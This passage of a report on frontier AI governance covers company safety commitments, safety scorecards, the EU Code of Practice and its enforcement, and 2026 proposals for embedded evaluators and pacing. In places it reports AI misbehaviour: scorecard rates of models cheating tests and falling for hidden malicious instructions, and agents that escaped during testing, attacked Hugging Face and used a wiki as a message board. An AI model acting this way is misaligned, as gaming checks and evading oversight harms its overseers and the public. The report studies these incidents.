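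The frameworks shared some weaknesses. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Such thresholds do not meet the Seoul text's own condition. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. Several, including OpenAI, assessed their risks relative to those of competitors, and Stelling and colleagues also warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

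These percentages are harsh, partly because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. SaferAI, which produced the study, based the criteria on a risk management model it had helped to develop. The researchers scored what companies wrote, so a company might manage risk better or worse than its framework suggests. The comparison with peers is harder to dismiss because it measures each company only against what at least one competitor has already promised.

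The promise not to build a model whose risks cannot be controlled has held up least well. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, for example, removed its pledge that February. The Seoul text has no exception for a company whose rivals continue development, though it lets companies change how they meet its goals. A company can therefore argue that it has only revised its approach, but in the most extreme cases this is hard to reconcile with the promise's plain wording.

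### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival systems by "meaningful margins" on common tests. It published no safety report with the model, and days later made it available to all free users. Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics saw this as a breach of the promises Google had made to the White House and in Seoul.

Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the release was experimental. She said the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, its usual safety document, once the model was ready for full release. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the model, with only a short section on safety. Fortune quoted one governance expert who called the information "meager", while Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". On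 28 April Google added 17 pages of test results, which showed that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, published the letter. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had examined the model. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. But Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

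PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* cites two paragraphs of the Seoul text. The first paragraph commits companies to assess risks before release and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said it had tested the model internally before release, so PauseAI accuses it of violating only the spirit of that paragraph. The eighth paragraph commits companies to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. Google did not do this even when journalists asked directly in April. It answered only after the letter, five months after release.

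The complaint about the eighth paragraph is convincing. The complaint about delay is weaker, because neither the White House nor the Seoul text set a deadline for reports on individual models. Yet a report is most useful to the public and to rivals when the model comes out. Google could follow the wording and still let hundreds of millions of people use a model before reporting publicly how it was tested.

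Other developers also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released a tool called Deep Research in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days late. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by the end of August. PauseAI's British director said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. The British government had few ways to penalize any of these companies. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, had said before the 2024 election that he would require companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, the government had reportedly delayed its planned law so that it could stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

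### The newest scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta came fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above C− on preventing AI from threatening humanity's survival. The institute is not a neutral judge, since its chair, Max Tegmark, said the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", but the experts assigned the grades. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a given model behaves in use.

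University researchers compile the narrower Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, with the Forum's members in the middle. The researchers had added new questions and companies, which explains an unknown part of the fall. Even so, the averages provide no evidence that the promises of 2023 started a lasting rise in openness.

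A third scorecard, run by the safety company Gray Swan, uses 17 tests to track how the models behave, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test measures how often a model cheats to get a high score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's newest models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another test hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Two other Google models did best on this test, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time.

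Company-wide grades hide such differences. Google's results ranged from very good to very bad, depending on the model and the test. IBM was the most transparent company in one ranking but came seventh in the study by Wang and colleagues. xAI did poorly on all three of the newer scorecards even though it had signed the Seoul commitments, so signing did not guarantee good practice.

### New standards or existing plans

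On one view, the two sets of commitments mattered even where companies kept them badly, because they gave governments a template that lawmakers could make compulsory. The British government built on six of the White House promises, and the Seoul text repeated the list and added safety frameworks. The European Code of Practice and California's SB 53 now require large developers to produce such frameworks. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies, while Stelling and colleagues found twelve at the end of 2025.

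The other view is that the companies promised what they already intended to do. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy eight months before Seoul. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories scored higher because the promises suited the way they already worked. Four leading developers weakened their own versions of the promise to pause when keeping it began to look like a disadvantage.

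Each view probably fits a different group of companies. Anthropic had a framework before any government asked for one, so the Seoul text mostly recorded its existing practice. Companies that wrote their first framework between the Seoul and Paris summits had a public deadline, which is a plausible reason they acted. But the Future of Life Institute found that five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached, so some of the progress since then may be due to law.

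Comparing the same companies before and after they signed would provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues scored each company at a single date, but researchers could apply the same 30 indicators to archived company websites from 2022 onwards. If signing changed behaviour, IBM and Nvidia should have improved faster after September 2023 than similar companies that had not signed. Researchers would have to allow for the possibility that companies already planning to improve were more willing to sign. The study of Responsible Care had the reverse problem, because dirtier companies were more likely to join.

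Company records could show what the websites don't, such as whether a safety team got its budget before or after the government approached the company. Drafts of the White House text among those records could show which promises the companies had resisted. The strongest evidence that the commitments changed a company's behavior would be a profitable release delayed because of a promise made in Washington or Seoul. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly attributed their delays to their own safety policies, security failures or the dangers of a particular model.

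## The European Union's Code of Practice

Companies that broke the promises they made in Washington and Seoul risked only their reputations. In July 2025 the European Union (EU) published a code of practice backed by law. The code covers general-purpose AI models such as GPT and Claude, which can write, program and answer questions. Signing is voluntary, but the law binds every company that offers such a model in Europe. The EU convened the companies, brokered and endorsed the text, and now enforces the law.

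### How a voluntary code fits a compulsory law

The EU's 2024 AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model basic duties, such as keeping technical documents and publishing a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (dangers of large-scale harm), protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

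The Act leaves open how to do most of this, and the code offers one way. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while its safety and security chapter is for those with Article 55 duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than under other methods. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means.

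Signing the code adds few legal duties but makes it easier for a company to prove that it meets its existing ones. For example, a signatory that must assess whether its model could help hackers can show the regulator that it followed the code's steps. A company that hasn't signed has to convince the regulator that its own method satisfies the Act.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that observers expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies do face pressure to sign, but refusing is legal.

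### The drafters and the dispute over industry influence

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code. The chairs of the safety chapter describe nine months of work in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that the experts published drafts and collected written comments from four working groups and a larger plenary. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and campaigners, according to EOC's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) notes that the final text came out on 10 July 2025 instead of 2 May.

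Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, presented the companies' part in drafting the code as an advantage. ASIS International quotes her as saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs." Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that the large model providers had separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far less access.

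The code leaves companies some important choices, though Meta's refusal to sign suggests that they did not get everything they wanted. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as compliance. She points out that deciding when a test is conclusive or when to stop testing is a judgment about safety, but companies do not have to disclose it as one. She proposes a public classification of such choices to make them visible without telling companies what to decide.

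### From risk assessment to incident report

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments on safety and security. A signatory starts by writing a safety framework, as companies promised in Seoul, and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must then examine four dangers:

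- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The company also has to look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights. For each risk, it develops scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It runs lighter tests during development and completes a full assessment before release.

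Next, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. It sorts each risk into tiers, usually according to what a model can do, and adds a safety margin because tests can miss things. Suppose a company's highest tier for cyberattacks begins when a model can break into a well-defended network in half of all attempts, and its margin is 10 percentage points. A model that succeeds 45% of the time then counts as reaching that tier. The company must show that its safeguards are good enough or hold the model back until they are. The Seoul text contained a similar promise. Under the Code, the company still chooses both the threshold and the margin, but a regulator can demand its reasoning.

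Independent outside evaluators must also test the model before release, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early but found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could apply often because few organisations can do this work. Virkkunen has said that advanced models are increasingly hard to assess and that the Commission sent companies guidance on outside evaluation, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

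By the time the company releases the model, it sends the AI Office a report explaining why it accepted the risks. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce those risks. The regulator can therefore check the company's work, but competitors have little evidence that the company is following the code.

The company must also decide who is responsible for these risks internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four tasks: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' frameworks were furthest behind their peers' best practice in the area of governance.

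After release, the company monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline for the first report runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

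### Who signed and who refused

The first list of signatories had about 26 companies. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Many of the others are small European companies that probably have no model powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply, so the number of signatures overstates how many companies took on its obligations.

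xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright rules an overreach, according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. It must show that it meets its transparency and copyright duties in some other way.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that the company saw it as a brake on innovation and thought Europe was taking "the wrong path on AI". Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, also said that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty, whereas the Commission claims that signing makes a company's legal position clearer. Both can be true, because following the code settles how a company proves compliance but may commit it to steps that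 a court would not have found the Act to require.

TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were still absent in September 2026.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before ordering changes, the Commission normally holds talks in which the company can offer commitments,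 which the Commission can then make binding.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. Mätzler's date is probably more accurate, because his firm represents model providers and dealt with the requests directly. Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models, some of them Chinese, had received questions about safety, and about 20 companies had received questions about copyright and training data.

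The attacks by AI agents that summer soon became the main test of the law. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

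On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen acknowledged Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, and said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

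KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the Commission on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, but might not do so until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

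Any case against them will have to address the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market, because the attacks happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament have complained that this gap leaves Europeans unprotected. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission could also argue that the escapes show poor risk assessment, since Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Courts have not yet ruled on either argument. If the Commission loses, its powers will begin only after much of the danger has arisen inside the companies.

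The AI Office also has a small staff for the job. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it had 145 employees in July, 34 of them working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups warn that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

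The EU's access to models also depends partly on the US government. According to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. President Trump has accused the EU of targeting American companies, so a large fine could also bring retaliation.

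### The burden on smaller developers

The safety chapter mostly avoids a common objection to such codes, that large companies can afford the lawyers and evaluators while small ones cannot. It covers only models that pose systemic risk, and few small companies train them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A modern AI chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second would need about 7 million hours to do that many. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the final training run would cost about $14 million, not counting staff, data or failed experiments.

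Many more companies build products on someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Adding a firm's own documents to a chatbot takes far less than that.

The basic duties on documentation and copyright also apply to smaller providers, for whom the maximum fine is larger relative to revenue. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with sales of €20 million could in principle lose three quarters of a year's revenue, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate. Yet the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, criticised Europe's silence after the attack on Hugging Face, so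 at least some small firms want stricter enforcement against large ones.

A threshold based on computing power can also miss capable models. DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed GPT-4, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text. A standard rule of thumb, six times the product of those two numbers, puts its training at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but it has to notice the danger first. As training becomes more efficient, capable models will fall below the threshold more often unless the EU lowers it.

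### Whether the law evens out competition

Virkkunen has warned that fierce competition may lead companies to release products without enough testing. A law can counter this by imposing the same cost on careful and careless companies, or by taking away what a careless one gains. The maximum fine does this only weakly, since 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' sales. If a company thought it had a one in three chance of receiving that fine, its expected loss would be less than four days' sales, and an early release could easily be worth more. Losing the European market would hurt much more, but no one knows whether the Commission would use its power to exclude a leading American developer.

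Some evidence suggests that the law has changed what signatories do. American developers published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though American state law set some of those deadlines. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. But its leaders reportedly knew about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly, and the Commission would not say when the report arrived. Companies also cannot report incidents they have not noticed, and OpenAI at first failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

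There is less evidence that the code has affected release dates. OpenAI and Anthropic did not attribute any of their major delays of 2026 to it. Meta withheld a version of its Llama model that handles images from Europe in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, but that was a year before the code existed. A delay confined to Europe would also do little for safety, since someone elsewhere could use the same model to attack a European company. The code would do more good if companies tested to its standard before releasing a model anywhere, which is plausible because they usually train one model for the whole world.

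Meta has gained no obvious advantage by refusing to sign the code. Refusing was never likely to bring much freedom, because the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign, and Meta has to defend its own methods. It also still trails OpenAI and Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index. Meta delayed Muse for safety work, while xAI, which signed the safety chapter, received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute. However, five companies are too few to separate the effect of signing from their other differences.

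Developers that do little business in Europe, such as those that sell mainly in China or the United States, have more to gain from carelessness because a fine or ban matters less to them. Open-weight models are even harder to control because the Commission can order a developer to stop offering one in the EU but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

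## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier development together

The European rules apply to each developer separately and do not limit how fast the field as a whole advances. In 2026 leaders of several frontier developers said that such a limit might be necessary and that no company could impose it alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the most detailed plan in two essays, in September and November. The plan relies on outside evaluators to show that each company is keeping its commitments. Critics question the evaluators' independence, China's willingness to join and Anthropic's motives, and some think the plan would slow AI far too little.

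### Coordinated pausing, a scheme from 2023

Three years before Amodei's essays, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that developers stop together whenever a test reveals a serious danger. Their scheme has four stages:

1. Trigger: developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails stops certain research and development.
2. Notice: the other developers learn that someone has found a dangerous capability.
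3. Pause: they stop related work as well.
4. Resumption: developers study the capability and add safeguards, and they restart only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can plan an attack on a power grid. If it stops work alone, its rivals may overtake it. It loses much less by reporting the danger if they have to stop similar work too.

A company could still avoid the trigger by choosing easy tests. Alaga and Schuett considered four versions of the scheme, in which companies pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, share a single auditor, or obey a law. A shared auditor or a law would make it harder to choose easy tests. Alaga and Schuett saw antitrust law as a major obstacle.

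### A conditional promise and the employees' letter

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide, which Axios describes as the first explicit call from a frontier developer to do so. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same. Such a promise suits a collective action problem, because a company only has to slow down if its rivals do too. But it also means that one rival can prevent the pause by refusing. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's promise as one it would never have to keep, since some competitor would always refuse.

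More than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

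The letter did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, so the letter was not purely an employee revolt. He also said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Some signatories wanted much more than the letter asked for. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow the race.

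### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei went further than the letter and argued that companies should slow down now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and that the attack on Hugging Face, he thought, could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for this forecast.

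His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its systems and staff. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government support for legal reasons.
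3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei wanted governments to make the first step compulsory. Because laws take time, he also wanted companies to voluntarily start setting standards together, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

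Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not think developers needed to wait for one another. A company that supports a joint slowdown gives up little until the others agree to one, so Altman's promise was more useful evidence than the general statements of support.

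### Five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation for the United States. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises its five principles:

- Risk assessment: companies must assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally.
- Testing and auditing: independent testers examine models, and the government can block those it considers unsafe.
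- Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer must admit them.
- A speed limit: a company waits, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before it uses a powerful new model to develop more advanced successors.
- Pacing: companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The speed limit is the most specific of these. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from speeding out of control. A qualified agency could extend its waiting period. Anthropic's own 14-day rule is a shorter version of the same limit.

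In a hypothetical case, a developer's next model needs 12 months of research at human speed. The developer's current model doubles that speed, and a newly trained one triples it. With no wait, the developer uses the new model immediately and finishes in four months. With a 90-day wait, it completes half the research in three months using the current model, then the other half in two months using the new one. The wait therefore delays the next model by one month. A 14-day wait would delay it by about five days.

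The limit would matter more if models did nearly all the research. A new model might then build its successor within days, but the successor could not start on the next model until its own wait had ended. A 90-day wait would allow about four such generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 26.

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable when they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed the new law. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with both points but suspects that companies could game compulsory risk reports without much difficulty. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

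### What embedded evaluators can see

A developer cannot safely slow down if its only evidence that a rival is doing the same is the rival's public statements. Embedded evaluators are supposed to provide better evidence by watching a company's work as it happens. Amodei wants them to check training methods as well as finished models, verify that the company follows its stated practices, and report incidents. In principle, someone with access to internal records could see when a training run began or whether researchers had used a new model in their work during its waiting period.

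Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had begun working with this kind of access. They have company computers, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, which concerns whether models behave as their developers intend. Staff cannot share customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' internal design.

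Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
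| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle level | METR |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can redact information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed. These terms followed a dispute over outside reviews. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing leaks of trade secrets, wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access.

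The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models. An evaluator that knows the secrets of several developers would be an attractive target. But to judge a model's risks, an evaluator may need the information its developer most wants to protect, such as its training methods.

### What METR found

METR published its most detailed study of Anthropic on 5 November. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed that this work had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded programme. The study is still the best available example of what an outside team can learn with deep access.

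Between 12 August and 29 October, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to study how fast Anthropic was improving its models. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). To measure the change in speed, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable calculations gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

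METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. As Infobae notes in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that it may exaggerate real improvement.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument for keeping methods secret. Rivals deciding whether to slow down mainly need to know how fast Anthropic is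 moving, and METR could publish that. But learning that Anthropic is moving twice as fast may also persuade them to speed up.

METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November study. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

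This disagreement is good evidence that METR will contradict a company that gives it access. It also exposes a gap in Amodei's plan, under which embedded evaluators check and report but are not given the power to stop a training run. If a company and its evaluators disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, someone else has to settle it, and no US agency yet has that job.

OpenAI has moved more slowly on its matching promise. By mid-October it had not presented a plan for embedding evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. OpenAI was already familiar with outside scrutiny, since METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November essay, Mowshowitz credited developers with letting evaluators in, but thought evaluators still had less access than employees because companies wanted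 to protect intellectual property.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. METR comes close to meeting this condition. Its funding comes from donations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and it took no payment for the November study, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

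Accenture, a consulting company, is a harder case. In September it announced a partnership with Anthropic in which its AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, but Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An earlier Anthropic proposal for legislation called for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer. It also suggested assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

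Anthropic defends paying its evaluators by arguing that no better system exists yet and that waiting for one would leave it with no evaluators. This justifies company funding at the start, but not for long. An evaluator that loses a contract after a harsh report has a reason to write a milder one next time. A company that chooses its evaluator has similar power even if it pays nothing, and both Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own.

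Personal ties are harder to remove. Few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and many of them learned to do so at the leading developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Evaluators who work inside a company may also hope to be hired by it. Bank supervision, which Anthropic cites as its model, faces similar problems, but bank examiners answer to a government agency with legal powers. A waiting period before evaluators could take jobs at companies they had assessed would help, though it might discourage some of the few qualified people.

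Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and that reading internal documents would take most of their time. For comparison, INPO sent about 20 people to inspect a single nuclear site. Money need not be the obstacle, since Anthropic's planned $1 billion works out at $200 million a year, about 1% of what it was spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

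### Whether companies would use the extra time well

Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. He believes that with one or two extra years, they could greatly reduce the danger. He would spend the time on running companies more carefully, aligning models with human values, testing them, and studying what happens inside them, which is called interpretability.

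Sceptics can answer that a delay would not oblige a company to do this work. The company could spend the time preparing a faster training run, while chips kept improving. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a partial solution. The government would define a threshold at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. It would encourage developers who crossed it to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are still unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly.

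The proposal needs someone to check what counts as safety work. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more useful for building its successor. Embedded evaluators might be able to judge such cases.

### Companies outside the deal and companies selling shares

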